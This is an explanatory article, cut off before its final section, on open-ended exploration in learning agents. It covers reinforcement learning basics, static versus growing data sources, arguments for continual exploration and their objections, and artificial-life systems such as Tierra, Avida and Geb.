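# Open-Ended Exploration and the Growth of Capability in Learning Agents

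## Learning agents, training data and exploration

In machine learning, open-ended exploration is a continual search for new training data or new tasks in a space with no fixed limit. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that a learning system needs this kind of search to keep broadening its abilities, because learning from any fixed source of data eventually levels off. Researchers who simulate evolution on computers had discussed similar ideas for decades. Both groups use a few technical terms, most of which can be explained using the example of a robot in a maze.

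### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, then observes the result. For example, an agent controlling a simulated robot in a grid maze receives the robot's position at each step and moves it up, down, left or right. The maze is the agent's environment. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the rules that determine where each move leads. For a physical robot, even the wheels and motors usually count as part of the environment, because the program can only send them commands and observe the results.

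The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a small maze, the policy could be a table with one entry per square. In most systems relevant here, it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, which are its many internal numbers. A policy can also be partly random, for example choosing "left" with a probability of 70 per cent and "up" with a probability of 30 per cent.

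After each step the environment returns a number, the reward. The designer chooses how to award it, and that choice defines the task. Suppose the robot gets 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. One run from the starting square to the exit, or to a time limit, is an episode, after which the robot goes back to the start. The total reward from an episode is the return. With this reward a direct route and a rambling one both earn exactly 1, so designers commonly discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

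return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives after t steps. With γ = 0.95, an exit 20 steps away is worth about 0.36 and an exit 30 steps away about 0.21, so the shorter route is now worth more. Other choices of reward can go wrong. For example, if the designer rewards the robot for ending up close to the exit in a straight line, it may stop in a dead end on the wrong side of the last wall.

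### Learning from a dataset and learning by trial

There are two main ways to train the robot's network. The first, supervised learning, starts from examples that come with the right answer. Someone steers the robot through the maze by hand and records each square and the move they made there. The training program gives the network a square, measures how far its output is from the recorded move, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. It repeats this over the whole recording, many times if necessary. The dataset is complete before training begins, so if the driver never entered the western half of the maze, the network gets no examples from there.

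Reinforcement learning trains a robot without showing it the right answers. The robot tries moves and collects rewards, and the training program makes the moves that led to higher total reward more likely. When the only reward comes after dozens of steps, it is hard to tell which steps helped, so the method needs a great many episodes. Real robots are slow and expensive, and a badly trained one can be dangerous, so most of this training happens in a simulator. Jiang and colleagues note that many simulated copies running in parallel can gather billions of samples within a few hours.

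Today's large language models combine supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In the first stage, pretraining, the model sees a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This is a form of supervised learning in which the correct answers come from the text itself. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a pool of 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion for a Korean model. Both models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as using software tools.

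*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes that second stage in more detail. It covers a family of six models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained separate copies on five kinds of work: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The terms used for the maze also apply here. The model is the policy, and its actions are the tokens it writes, some of which call a tool. The environment might be a search engine, an isolated computer or another model simulating a customer. An episode is one attempt at one task, and the reward is the score that a checking program or a second model gives the result.

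During training, the model made between 8 and 128 attempts at each task, depending on the kind of work. The program compared each attempt's score with the average for that group, then made the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Finally, the team merged the five copies into a single model.

The choice of reward matters here as much as it does in the maze. On answerable factual questions, the *K2-Horizon* team gave a reward of 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting ignorance. A model therefore gets more reward on average on these questions by admitting ignorance whenever its chance of being right is below one in four.

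### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose the robot has found a route to the exit that takes 30 steps. It can repeat that route and collect its 0.21 every time, or it can spend some episodes looking for a shorter one that may not exist. Exploitation is using what it already knows, and exploration is trying something else to learn more. A plain supervised learner never faces this choice, because someone else has already chosen its data. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, and if it only exploits, it tends to settle on the first route that earns a reward.

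The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. In the standard version, the robot usually makes the move it currently rates best, but with a small probability, say one in ten, it picks one of its four moves at random. It then makes the best-rated move 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent. This method would try everything given unlimited time, but it can miss a lot in a realistic amount of time. If a shortcut begins with five moves in a row that the robot currently rates as inferior, the chance of making all five is 0.025 to the fifth power, or about one in 100 million each time the robot reaches the start of the shortcut, and each further move of this kind makes the chance forty times smaller.

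Researchers have therefore looked for more directed methods, such as giving the robot a bonus for entering squares it has rarely visited. Language models still rely heavily on chance. During reinforcement learning, *K2-Horizon* drew each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. For two of the five kinds of work, it also added a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out, so that the model would not collapse into a single way of answering.

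All of this is exploration inside one environment. Once the robot has found the shortest route, it can learn nothing more from the maze, however well it explores. To keep learning, it would need a different maze or a different sort of problem. Jiang and colleagues separate exploration within an environment, which is a search for the best solution to a given task, from exploration across environments, which is a search for tasks worth learning. The robot may have no part in the second search. A person or a separate program can pick the next maze, either at random or by judging what the robot is ready for.

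### Static data generators and new data

An agent that explores across many generated environments is still limited by what the generator can produce. A program that builds mazes by varying only the grid size, wall density and exit position could produce more mazes than a robot will ever see, and a robot trained on them would probably cope well with mazes in general. But no combination of those settings produces a locked door, a moving obstacle or a second robot.

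Such a program is a static data generator, a term that covers any fixed dataset and any simulator whose range of possible tasks does not change during training. Jiang and colleagues give two examples from games that researchers use as tests. Each game in the standard Atari collection starts in the same configuration every time. NetHack, a dungeon game, can present a different dungeon in every episode, but it is also static because the ways its dungeons can differ are fixed in advance. An agent that explores inside a simulator changes which of the available experiences it gets and how often, but it does not make new ones available.

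It is not always clear whether training is static. For its search training, *K2-Horizon* shuffled the tool names and the wording of the instructions so that the model would not memorise one interface. This variation stayed within limits that people had set beforehand. The questions also came from a prepared set, but the model could query the live web, which no one had fixed in advance. Whether this training counts as static depends on whether one looks at the questions or the web pages.

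"Choosing training data" can refer to two different activities. One is prioritized training, which means deciding which existing data to train on and how often. Before the reinforcement learning on scientific reasoning, the *K2-Horizon* team had the model attempt each problem eight times. The team removed every problem the model got right seven or eight times, since there was little left to learn from those, along with problems that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. From the rest it kept the 7,500 hardest. This selection made better use of the existing problems but added no new ones.

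Active collection means deciding what new data to obtain or create. Jiang and colleagues imagine a virtual assistant that answers questions about song lyrics poorly, so its developers send a web crawler to gather lyrics. This collection is active because the model's weakness determines what the developers collect. Gathering more text of every kind might also help, but much of it would repeat what the model has already learned.

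Data written by another model is a common but awkward case. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic, for example. Jiang and colleagues suggest viewing a generative model as a kind of dataset with adjustable settings. On that view, drawing more text from an unchanged model is still sampling from a static data generator, though a very large one. Widening the range of the data requires changing the model or giving it new material.

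The two activities form two nested loops. In the inner loop, the system trains on its current data, perhaps prioritizing some of it. In the outer loop, a person, a program or the system itself looks at how the training went and extends the data. Exploration is open-ended when there is always more to explore in the outer loop.

### Evolutionary algorithms

Much of the thinking about that outer loop comes from people who worked with evolutionary algorithms. These programs work broadly like biological evolution. They keep many candidate solutions at once and improve them by random change and selection. For the maze, a candidate is one set of weights for the robot's network, and the algorithm runs as follows.

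1. **Population.** The program creates, say, 100 networks with random weights. Most of them drive straight into a wall.
2. **Variation.** It copies some of the networks and makes small random changes to the copies (mutation). It may also mix the weights of two parents (recombination).
3. **Evaluation.** Each new network steers the robot for an episode and receives a score, its fitness. The score might be how close to the exit the robot finished.
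4. **Selection.** Networks with higher scores are more likely to survive and become parents. The others drop out, and the program returns to step 2.
5. **Archive.** Along the way, some algorithms store candidates outside the current population, so that later generations can branch from them or so that the program can compare new candidates with old ones.

Many evolutionary algorithms work well on simple problems without an archive, but selection removes variety. After enough generations, the population may consist of a hundred near-copies of one robot, all stuck in the same dead end, and the mediocre ancestor that once headed towards the exit is gone. An archive keeps that ancestor available. Much of the later research is about the harder question of what to archive.

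An evolutionary algorithm also has to balance exploration and exploitation. Variation does most of the exploring, and selection does most of the exploiting. The method is cruder than reinforcement learning because it uses only a final score and doesn't try to work out which moves earned it. But because it needs only a score, it can work on anything a program can copy, alter and score, such as a picture, a robot's body plan, a piece of software or a maze. A population of mazes can evolve alongside the population of robots that have to solve them, so the algorithm searches for new problems as well as solutions.

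Researchers informally call a process open-ended when it keeps producing new and meaningful things without a final goal, though they dispute how to define "new" and "meaningful" exactly. Natural evolution is an example, since no designer chose a fitness score for it and it did not stop when it reached some best organism. Two research communities study open-endedness. Artificial life researchers build software worlds to study how living systems work, while machine learning researchers hope that an open-ended process would produce steadily more capable agents.

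## The argument that growing capability requires continual exploration

Finding out what makes an agent steadily more capable requires a way to tell whether it has become more capable. Definitions of general intelligence that cover every possible task tend to be vague or impossible to compute, so Jiang and colleagues only compare models with one another on a stated set of tasks. Their argument for open-ended exploration depends on that comparison.

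### Comparing the generality of two models

Model A is more general than model B, relative to a set of tasks, if A passes more of the tasks than B and scores at least as high as B on every task B passes. The pass mark might be the lowest score at which a solution is of any use.

Suppose there are six tasks and the pass mark is 60.

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 80 | 40 |
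| Summarising a report | 75 | 50 |
| Fixing a software bug | 70 | 65 |
| Booking a train | 65 | 70 |
| Solving a geometry problem | 45 | 85 |
| Playing chess | 30 | 35 |

A passes four tasks and B passes three, but A is not more general, because B can do geometry and A cannot. B is not more general either, because it passes fewer tasks. Even if further training raised A's geometry score to 90, so that it passed five of the six tasks, A would not count as more general than B, because B would still be better at booking trains. Many pairs of models therefore cannot be ranked. Under this definition, a new version of a model that gains three skills but forgets one is also not more general than the old version.

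An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system whose relative generality keeps improving. This can continue indefinitely only if the set of tasks is unlimited, since with six tasks the number a system passes can rise at most six times. Unless they state otherwise, Jiang and colleagues take the set to include all tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. They add that an increasingly general intelligence will eventually overtake any system that does not keep improving, but this does not follow from the definition. If B is a system that does not keep improving, another system could learn new skills forever without matching B at geometry, and it would then never count as more general than B.

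### From static data to open-ended exploration

The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. No static data generator contains all the tasks people care about.
2. A learner confined to a static data generator eventually stops improving.
3. A learner that keeps its old skills, and keeps finding new tasks at the edge of its ability, goes on gaining skills.
4. Therefore a system becomes increasingly general if and only if it explores in an open-ended way.

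The claims about static data support the "only if" half of the conclusion. A static dataset can hold only a finite number of the endless facts about the world, and it becomes outdated as the world changes. A virtual assistant trained on a fixed collection of conversations would gradually fall behind on events, products and even the way people talk. A web simulator has the same weakness once real websites adopt layouts its designers did not include.

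Learning on a fixed set of tasks plateaus because the agent has nothing more to learn from tasks it has mastered, such as a maze whose shortest route it knows, and gets too little useful feedback from tasks far beyond its ability. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the example of AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. After about a month of training, it began to gain new abilities more slowly. They attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, so the example does not show that static tasks alone caused the plateau.

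The "if" half of the argument depends on the learner continuing to find tasks at the edge of its ability. Jiang and colleagues compare these tasks to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the things a child cannot yet do alone but can learn to do with help. They assume the agent retains what it has learned.

### Two earlier versions

Jiang and colleagues do not present the basic idea as new. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a program that invents its own tasks. It searches for a new task paired with a modified problem solver, and accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the task and the new solver can do both it and every task accepted so far. It then repeats the search, starting from the new solver. Because the program takes the first pair it can find and check, it favours simple tasks. An early task might be to copy the input to the output, but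 once the solver can copy any input, copying tasks no longer qualify.

Each solver that PowerPlay accepts is more general than the last, relative to the tasks accepted so far, but it may have lost abilities that the program never tested. Schmidhuber also warned that practice on self-invented tasks might not help with the tasks people set, and could slow the solver down. Jiang and colleagues' main objection is that a random search through possible programs is computationally infeasible. They want the current agent's strengths and weaknesses to guide the choice of tasks.

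Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn to produce general AI instead of leaving people to design the parts and fit them together. The algorithm would have to work out the structure of the network, how it learns, and the environments it learns in. Clune considered the environments the least studied of these and probably the hardest.

Darwinian evolution produced the human mind, which is evidence that this approach could work. But evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and a single success doesn't show that there is no other way. An AI-generating algorithm also doesn't have to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues note that if its goal were to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation, it could stop producing anything new once it succeeded.

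### The bootstrap problem

A learner can stop improving even with fresh data, because a model in use influences the data it is later trained on. Jiang and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem and illustrate it with an assistant that shops online. The assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often. Its developers use the pages it visits to refine their simulation of the web, which fills up with Amazon pages. Training in that simulation makes the assistant even better at using Amazon, and eventually it never visits another shop, although prices elsewhere may be much lower.

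A version with two shops and invented numbers shows why retraining does not help. Shop A saves the user 10 per cent on average, and shop B saves 15 per cent. The assistant estimates the saving at each shop and always buys from the one with the higher estimate. Its few early purchases from B happened to fall on bad days, so it starts with estimates of 10 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B. It makes 100 purchases, all from A, and retrains on the records. These confirm the estimate for A but contain nothing about B, so the estimate for B stays at 4 per cent. The same happens with the next 100 purchases. If each item has a list price of £50, the user misses out on an average of £250 in savings on every 100 purchases.

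The general form of this trap is a fixed-point equation:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ L(Z, θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, in this case the two estimates. D(θ*) is the distribution of data that the model collects when it acts on the values θ*. Z is one record from that data, L is the model's error on the record, and E is the average over all such records. "Argmin" means the values of θ with the smallest average error. The equation holds when retraining on the data that θ* produced gives θ* again.

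Let a and b be the two estimates, and let the error be the squared difference between the estimated and actual saving. When the estimates are (10, 4), every record comes from A, so the average error depends only on a and is smallest at a = 10. The pair (10, 4) therefore satisfies the equation, and the assistant is stuck at those estimates.

Occasional random choices would solve this problem. If the assistant picked a shop at random for one purchase in ten, about five purchases in every 100 would go to B. If those five were typical, the estimate for B would rise to 15 and the assistant would switch.

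But (10, 15) also satisfies the equation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the best available choice is a fixed point too. Suppose a third shop opens, with average savings of 25 per cent. An assistant that explores only A and B will never find it. It needs a search that can add new shops to the list.

Jiang and colleagues see the same feedback in recommendation systems that push people towards extreme content and in lending systems that widen social inequalities. A lender that turns down an applicant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have repaid. A learner can therefore stop improving on a stream of new data much as it can on a fixed dataset, which is why they insist on active collection.

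### Objections to the argument

A model can often do tasks that its training data did not contain. Jiang and colleagues accept that large models trained on huge datasets can be impressively general, and that more data should improve them further. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, through reinforcement learning as well as larger datasets. We can therefore infer little about what a model could learn to do from the gaps in its dataset. Future events are a harder problem because no dataset contains them, but a model with access to a search engine can look up many of them once they have happened, without retraining.

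The claim that no static data generator contains every task is also false if taken literally. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues observe that one could number all possible environments and combine them into a single universal environment, with the number as part of its state. This environment would contain every task without ever changing. An agent placed in it at random would almost always land somewhere useless, so it would still have to keep searching for tasks worth learning. The distinction between static and growing generators looks less important, because an agent could search forever within a large enough fixed space.

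An agent that has stopped improving may already be better than anyone needs. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained within the fixed rules of one game and beat the best human players. Someone who only wants a strong Go opponent, or the shortest route through one maze, has no need for endless growth. Jiang and colleagues reply that most open-world tasks, including question answering and driving, demand ever more sophisticated reasoning. This is convincing for question answering, since people ask harder questions as they learn more, but less so for driving, since most passengers would be content with a car that never crashed.

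The learner's finite size also limits its growth. A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision, has a finite number of possible settings. If each version of the network must be more general than the last, meaning that it passes more tasks, then no setting can repeat. The series must therefore end, however well the agent explores.

For a large network, this theoretical limit is very remote, but practical difficulties start much sooner. Schmidhuber expected that it would become harder and harder for PowerPlay to add new tasks without forgetting old ones, and AdA levelled off partly because its network was too small. Jiang and colleagues treat forgetting as a separate research problem. Developers can put off the limit by enlarging the network or giving the agent external storage.

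Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed start from the same limitation and conclude that agents must never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They call this the "big world hypothesis" and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. Their argument is a good reason to keep learning, but continual learning does not guarantee growing generality. An agent that dropped old skills to make room for new ones could learn forever without becoming more general in the relative sense. Sutton does not think agents have to lose skills this way, and calls the sudden forgetting seen in neural networks "totally curable".

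The "if and only if" claim may also be circular. Jiang and colleagues expect an open-ended explorer to surpass any process with "less effective exploration". If "effective" means that the exploration leads to more capability, the claim is true by definition and cannot be tested. Their description of open-ended exploration as something "which continually broadens the agent's capabilities" raises the same problem. To test the claim, one has to judge the exploration without looking at how capable the agent became. Their basic definition, a continual search in a space with no fixed limit, allows this.

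On that definition the "if" half of the claim is false, and Jiang and colleagues in effect concede this. A process could give an agent an endless series of new mazes and keep enlarging its memory to cope with them, yet the agent would still only be good at mazes. It would become endlessly more general relative to the set of all mazes, but hardly more general relative to the tasks people care about. Similarly, an agent that could do anything in the building game Minecraft could not be trusted to drive a car. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a single formula for choosing new tasks that are varied, that the agent can learn from, and that stay close to examples people value.

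The "only if" half holds up better, as long as it refers to the long run and a growing set of tasks. A broad static dataset might be enough over a few years or for a fixed list of tasks.

### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by reasoning from the finished system rather than its training. They call a system open-ended, roughly, if an observer keeps finding its output new and can keep learning from it. They define artificial superhuman intelligence as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Individuals and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI that outperforms people across such a range must therefore also be capable of open-ended invention.

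Hughes and colleagues also doubt that developers will reach superhuman capability just by training models on ever more existing data. They accept that a static dataset could be enough in principle, because any superhuman system will have consumed a finite amount of data, and someone could have assembled all of it beforehand. But they think it unlikely that anyone could do so efficiently. The data would have to show how ideas develop and how inventions come about, and people seldom record those processes neatly or completely. An agent that forms hypotheses and tests them produces such records as it works.

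This claim is weaker than "if and only if" and easier to defend. It also concerns the resources required, which could change if people or AI systems began to record far more of how they make discoveries.

As a test of the main argument, suppose a system has permanently fixed weights and beats every living expert at everything people now do. It also has a laboratory and a permanent notebook, so it can run an experiment, record the result and use it to plan the next one. Its discoveries could keep surprising and teaching people until the notebook was full. The system would be open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense even though its training was over. This fits their argument well, but it means that open-ended discovery does not always require retraining, because the system can explore while it is in use.

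Without the laboratory and the notebook, the system can only answer each question from what it already knows. It still beats any expert on any single question, and people might keep finding its answers new for decades. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that someone reading Wikipedia in a sensible order would keep finding new and understandable things until their memory was full. But an observer with enough memory would eventually stop being surprised, and a community of human scientists working for a century would discover things the system could not.

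Whether this second system is superhuman depends on what "a wide range of tasks" means. If the range includes a century of research, the system is not superhuman, and superhuman AI has to be open-ended almost by definition. If being better than any expert at each existing task is enough, the system is a counterexample to the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because, as training went on, it kept finding strategies that were new to expert players. Yet its developers could then have stopped training it and still had a program that beat everyone. The practical argument against stopping is that a system that no longer learns cannot repair its weaknesses by itself. Researchers later found such a weakness in reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

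### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the supply of useful human data is running out, and that imitating people is unlikely to take AI far beyond what people can do. The data that replaces it has to improve as the agent does, and they expect a strong agent to outgrow "any static procedure" for generating synthetic data.

They propose that agents learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, lasting months or years. Rewards would come from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. An agent that learns only from expert opinion cannot discover a better strategy if the expert fails to see its value.

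Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs created by people, generated another 100 million by working with the proof checker, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can go well beyond the human examples it started from. It is weaker evidence against static data generators, because the proof checker's rules stayed the same throughout and still allowed for far more worthwhile problems than AlphaProof could use up.

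Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this approach commercially. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton call for better methods of exploring the real world but do not specify how an agent should decide which experiences to seek. An agent that learns from its own experience can have the same problem as the shopping assistant, because its habits determine what it sees. It would still need a way to choose what to try next.

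## Open-ended evolution in artificial worlds

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for about four billion years. Artificial life researchers want software that does the same, but their programs usually produce a burst of new forms and then stop. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the standard ingredients of natural selection (variation, heredity and selection) are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for an endless series of creative solutions.

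Once every robot in a population takes the shortest route through a maze, nearly all mutants do worse and selection removes them. Evolution can go further only if the criterion for success changes.

### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that most earlier simulations were limited because their designers fixed the list of genes, the forms each gene could take and the fitness score in advance. He built a world called Tierra that has no fitness score. Its creatures are computer programs that copy themselves, and a program succeeds by leaving many copies.

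Ray placed one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a block of memory with room for 60,000. The program copies itself into free memory, and the copy runs on its own simulated processor. The programs take turns running for a short time, and random errors occasionally change an instruction. When the memory fills up, the system kills programs, generally the oldest first. Programs therefore compete for processor time and memory.

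A random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it, so Ray designed a more robust language with only 32 instructions. A jump in this language specifies a short pattern, such as 0001, and goes to the nearest place in memory with the opposite pattern, 1110, instead of to a numbered address. That place may be inside another creature, whose code the first creature can run but not overwrite.

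Parasites soon appeared, which were shorter programs that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hyper-parasites then appeared and exploited the parasites. Ray (1995) describes one that differed from the original program in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the location and size stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, that processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

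In the resulting uniform communities, Ray saw creatures that could reproduce only in groups, whose members passed control to one another. Cheats then invaded the groups and, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, accepted control but never passed it on.

Ray had planned none of these strategies and described the evolution as open-ended, but it did not last. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, reports that Tierra produces a rich variety of organisms at first and then peters out. He also measured the creatures' complexity, meaning roughly the number of instructions that their behaviour depends on. A simple version of the measure is

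complexity ≈ length − Σ log₃₂ nᵢ

where nᵢ is how many of the 32 instructions would work equally well at position i. A position where only one instruction works adds 1 to the complexity, and a position where any instruction works adds nothing.

Over a run of 6 billion instructions, the longest creatures grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. By Standish's fuller estimate, the original 80-instruction program had a complexity of about 70, compared with about 34 for a 397-instruction program that appeared halfway through the run, so most of the later program's extra length was padding. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that the figures depend on how one defines a creature's behaviour.

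Maley suggests in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that Tierra plateaued because, after the first parasites, most successful newcomers drove out older creatures instead of finding an unused resource. The population kept changing but did not become more diverse. Tierra fills up early, whereas life on Earth still leaves most incoming sunlight unused.

### Avida and stepping stones

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives its programs extra processor time for completing tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticises this approach because Avida's organisms do not interact directly and evolution would stagnate without tasks set by researchers. But researchers can switch the rewards on and off, which makes them useful for studying stepping stones, the intermediate results that make later ones reachable.

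*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complex function evolves. The function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move the data around. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

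Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations. In the main version, the team rewarded nine logic functions. Performing a function multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NAND operations the function needs. The simplest functions doubled the supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The team then withdrew some of the rewards.

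| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with a reward only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards. Organisms partway to EQU gained nothing from their progress, so selection did not preserve it.

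The 360 populations in the middle row covered every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. So a designer who wants a population to reach a difficult goal may not need to know the exact route, as long as enough possible intermediate steps earn a reward.

Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In one population, a mutation destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the team reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation that had appeared one step earlier. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the ancestors carrying those three mutations.

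Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler functions had biased their experiment toward success. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer if the question is how complex organs evolve, but the finite list of rewards is a problem for open-endedness. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the basic energy supply. After that, it can gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

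### Counting evolutionary activity

To tell whether a system has levelled off, researchers need to measure whether it is still producing useful innovations. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) measures how long innovations last, on the assumption that useful ones tend to survive.

An observer first chooses what to count, such as whole genotypes (complete sets of genes) or families of species. Each one is a component with its own counter, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The reading is the component's activity. Three statistics follow from the counters:

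- **Diversity** is the number of components present.
- **Mean activity** is the sum of their activities divided by the diversity.
- **New activity** covers only components whose activity has just reached a level that suggests they are useful. It is the sum of their activities divided by the diversity.

Suppose a world contains three genotypes with activities of 10, 40 and 100. Its diversity is 3 and its mean activity is 50. If activities between 35 and 45 count as newly significant, the new activity is 40 ÷ 3, or about 13.

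But a useless genotype can also survive for a long time by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. When an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduces, and when one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies too. The shadow has the same mutation rate as the real run, but a genotype's usefulness doesn't affect its survival there. The researchers set the threshold for significance at the activity level where a component is equally likely to come from either run, and they count only activity beyond the shadow's as adaptive.

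| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Some runs of Echo |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a simulated world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. It fell into class 1 both with almost no mutation, because a single genotype filled the world, and with extremely frequent mutation, because children hardly ever inherited their parents' genotype. Some settings in between produced class 2, but none produced class 3. The fossil record reached class 3 in two datasets, one of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 marine animal families. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system then in existence would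 reach class 3.

The comparison has weaknesses. The fossil record has no shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. "Unbounded" means that a statistic's maximum keeps growing forever, at least in proportion to time. No finite record can establish that, so every class 3 result is partly an extrapolation.

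### Geb and the dispute over the test

Alastair Channon built Geb, the first artificial system to pass. It is a grid of 400 squares with at most one agent in each. Every agent has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genes and takes its input from the networks of nearby agents. Agents can turn, move, mate or kill. As in Tierra, there is no fitness score, and all selection comes from what the agents do to one another.

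The first dominant species in every run turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce. Its members kept one another active through their network signals. Then "rebel" agents evolved, which used those signals to turn towards members of the dominant species and attack them. Later species were too complicated for Channon to interpret.

In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon counted the genetic rules that agents in Geb used to grow their networks. The number of different rules stayed bounded, unlike the number of families in the fossil record, but their mean activity kept growing and new activity stayed positive. Bedau and colleagues had allowed for this route to unbounded activity but had never observed it. Channon therefore placed Geb in class 3, but immediately looked for faults in the test and did not consider the result conclusive.

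One fault was that a single old gene could produce the result. If a world has 50 components and one of them survives for 5 million steps, that component alone adds 100,000 to the mean, even if the other 49 are short-lived. The other fault was that a shadow gradually diverges from the run it is supposed to match, until the two populations are no longer comparable.

Channon fixed both problems in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. He reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component gained a point only if it survived in the real run and disappeared from the shadow, and lost one if the reverse happened. He also checked the median, which one ancient gene cannot distort. Geb passed again, although five of the 20 runs died out or stagnated. Channon (2019) wrote in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* that no other system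 had passed the stricter test by then.

Maley had already questioned what passing the original test would prove, by building toy models meant to pass it. In one, parasites are 32-bit strings that spread across a grid of hosts, each with its own fixed string. The better a parasite's string matches a host's, the more easily the parasite displaces rivals there. Maley stopped the model when half the grid was full and classified its activity as unbounded. But Maley wrote that nobody would be satisfied with such a model as an example of open-ended evolution, because its products would never surprise anyone.

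Channon rejected the claim that the toy models pass the test. The parasite model shows less new activity than its own shadow, and Maley ran it only while the grid was still filling up. These objections are sound. Channon also cites experiments by Stout and Spector, who tried and failed to get unlifelike systems through the revised test.

Maley's broader point still holds, though. The test measures whether new components appear and persist, not what they do. For example, Channon concedes that identifying the new behaviours in Geb is impossible in practice. Passing the test is good evidence that selection is still preserving new genes, but weak evidence that the agents are becoming more capable.

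### Four proposed conditions and Chromaria

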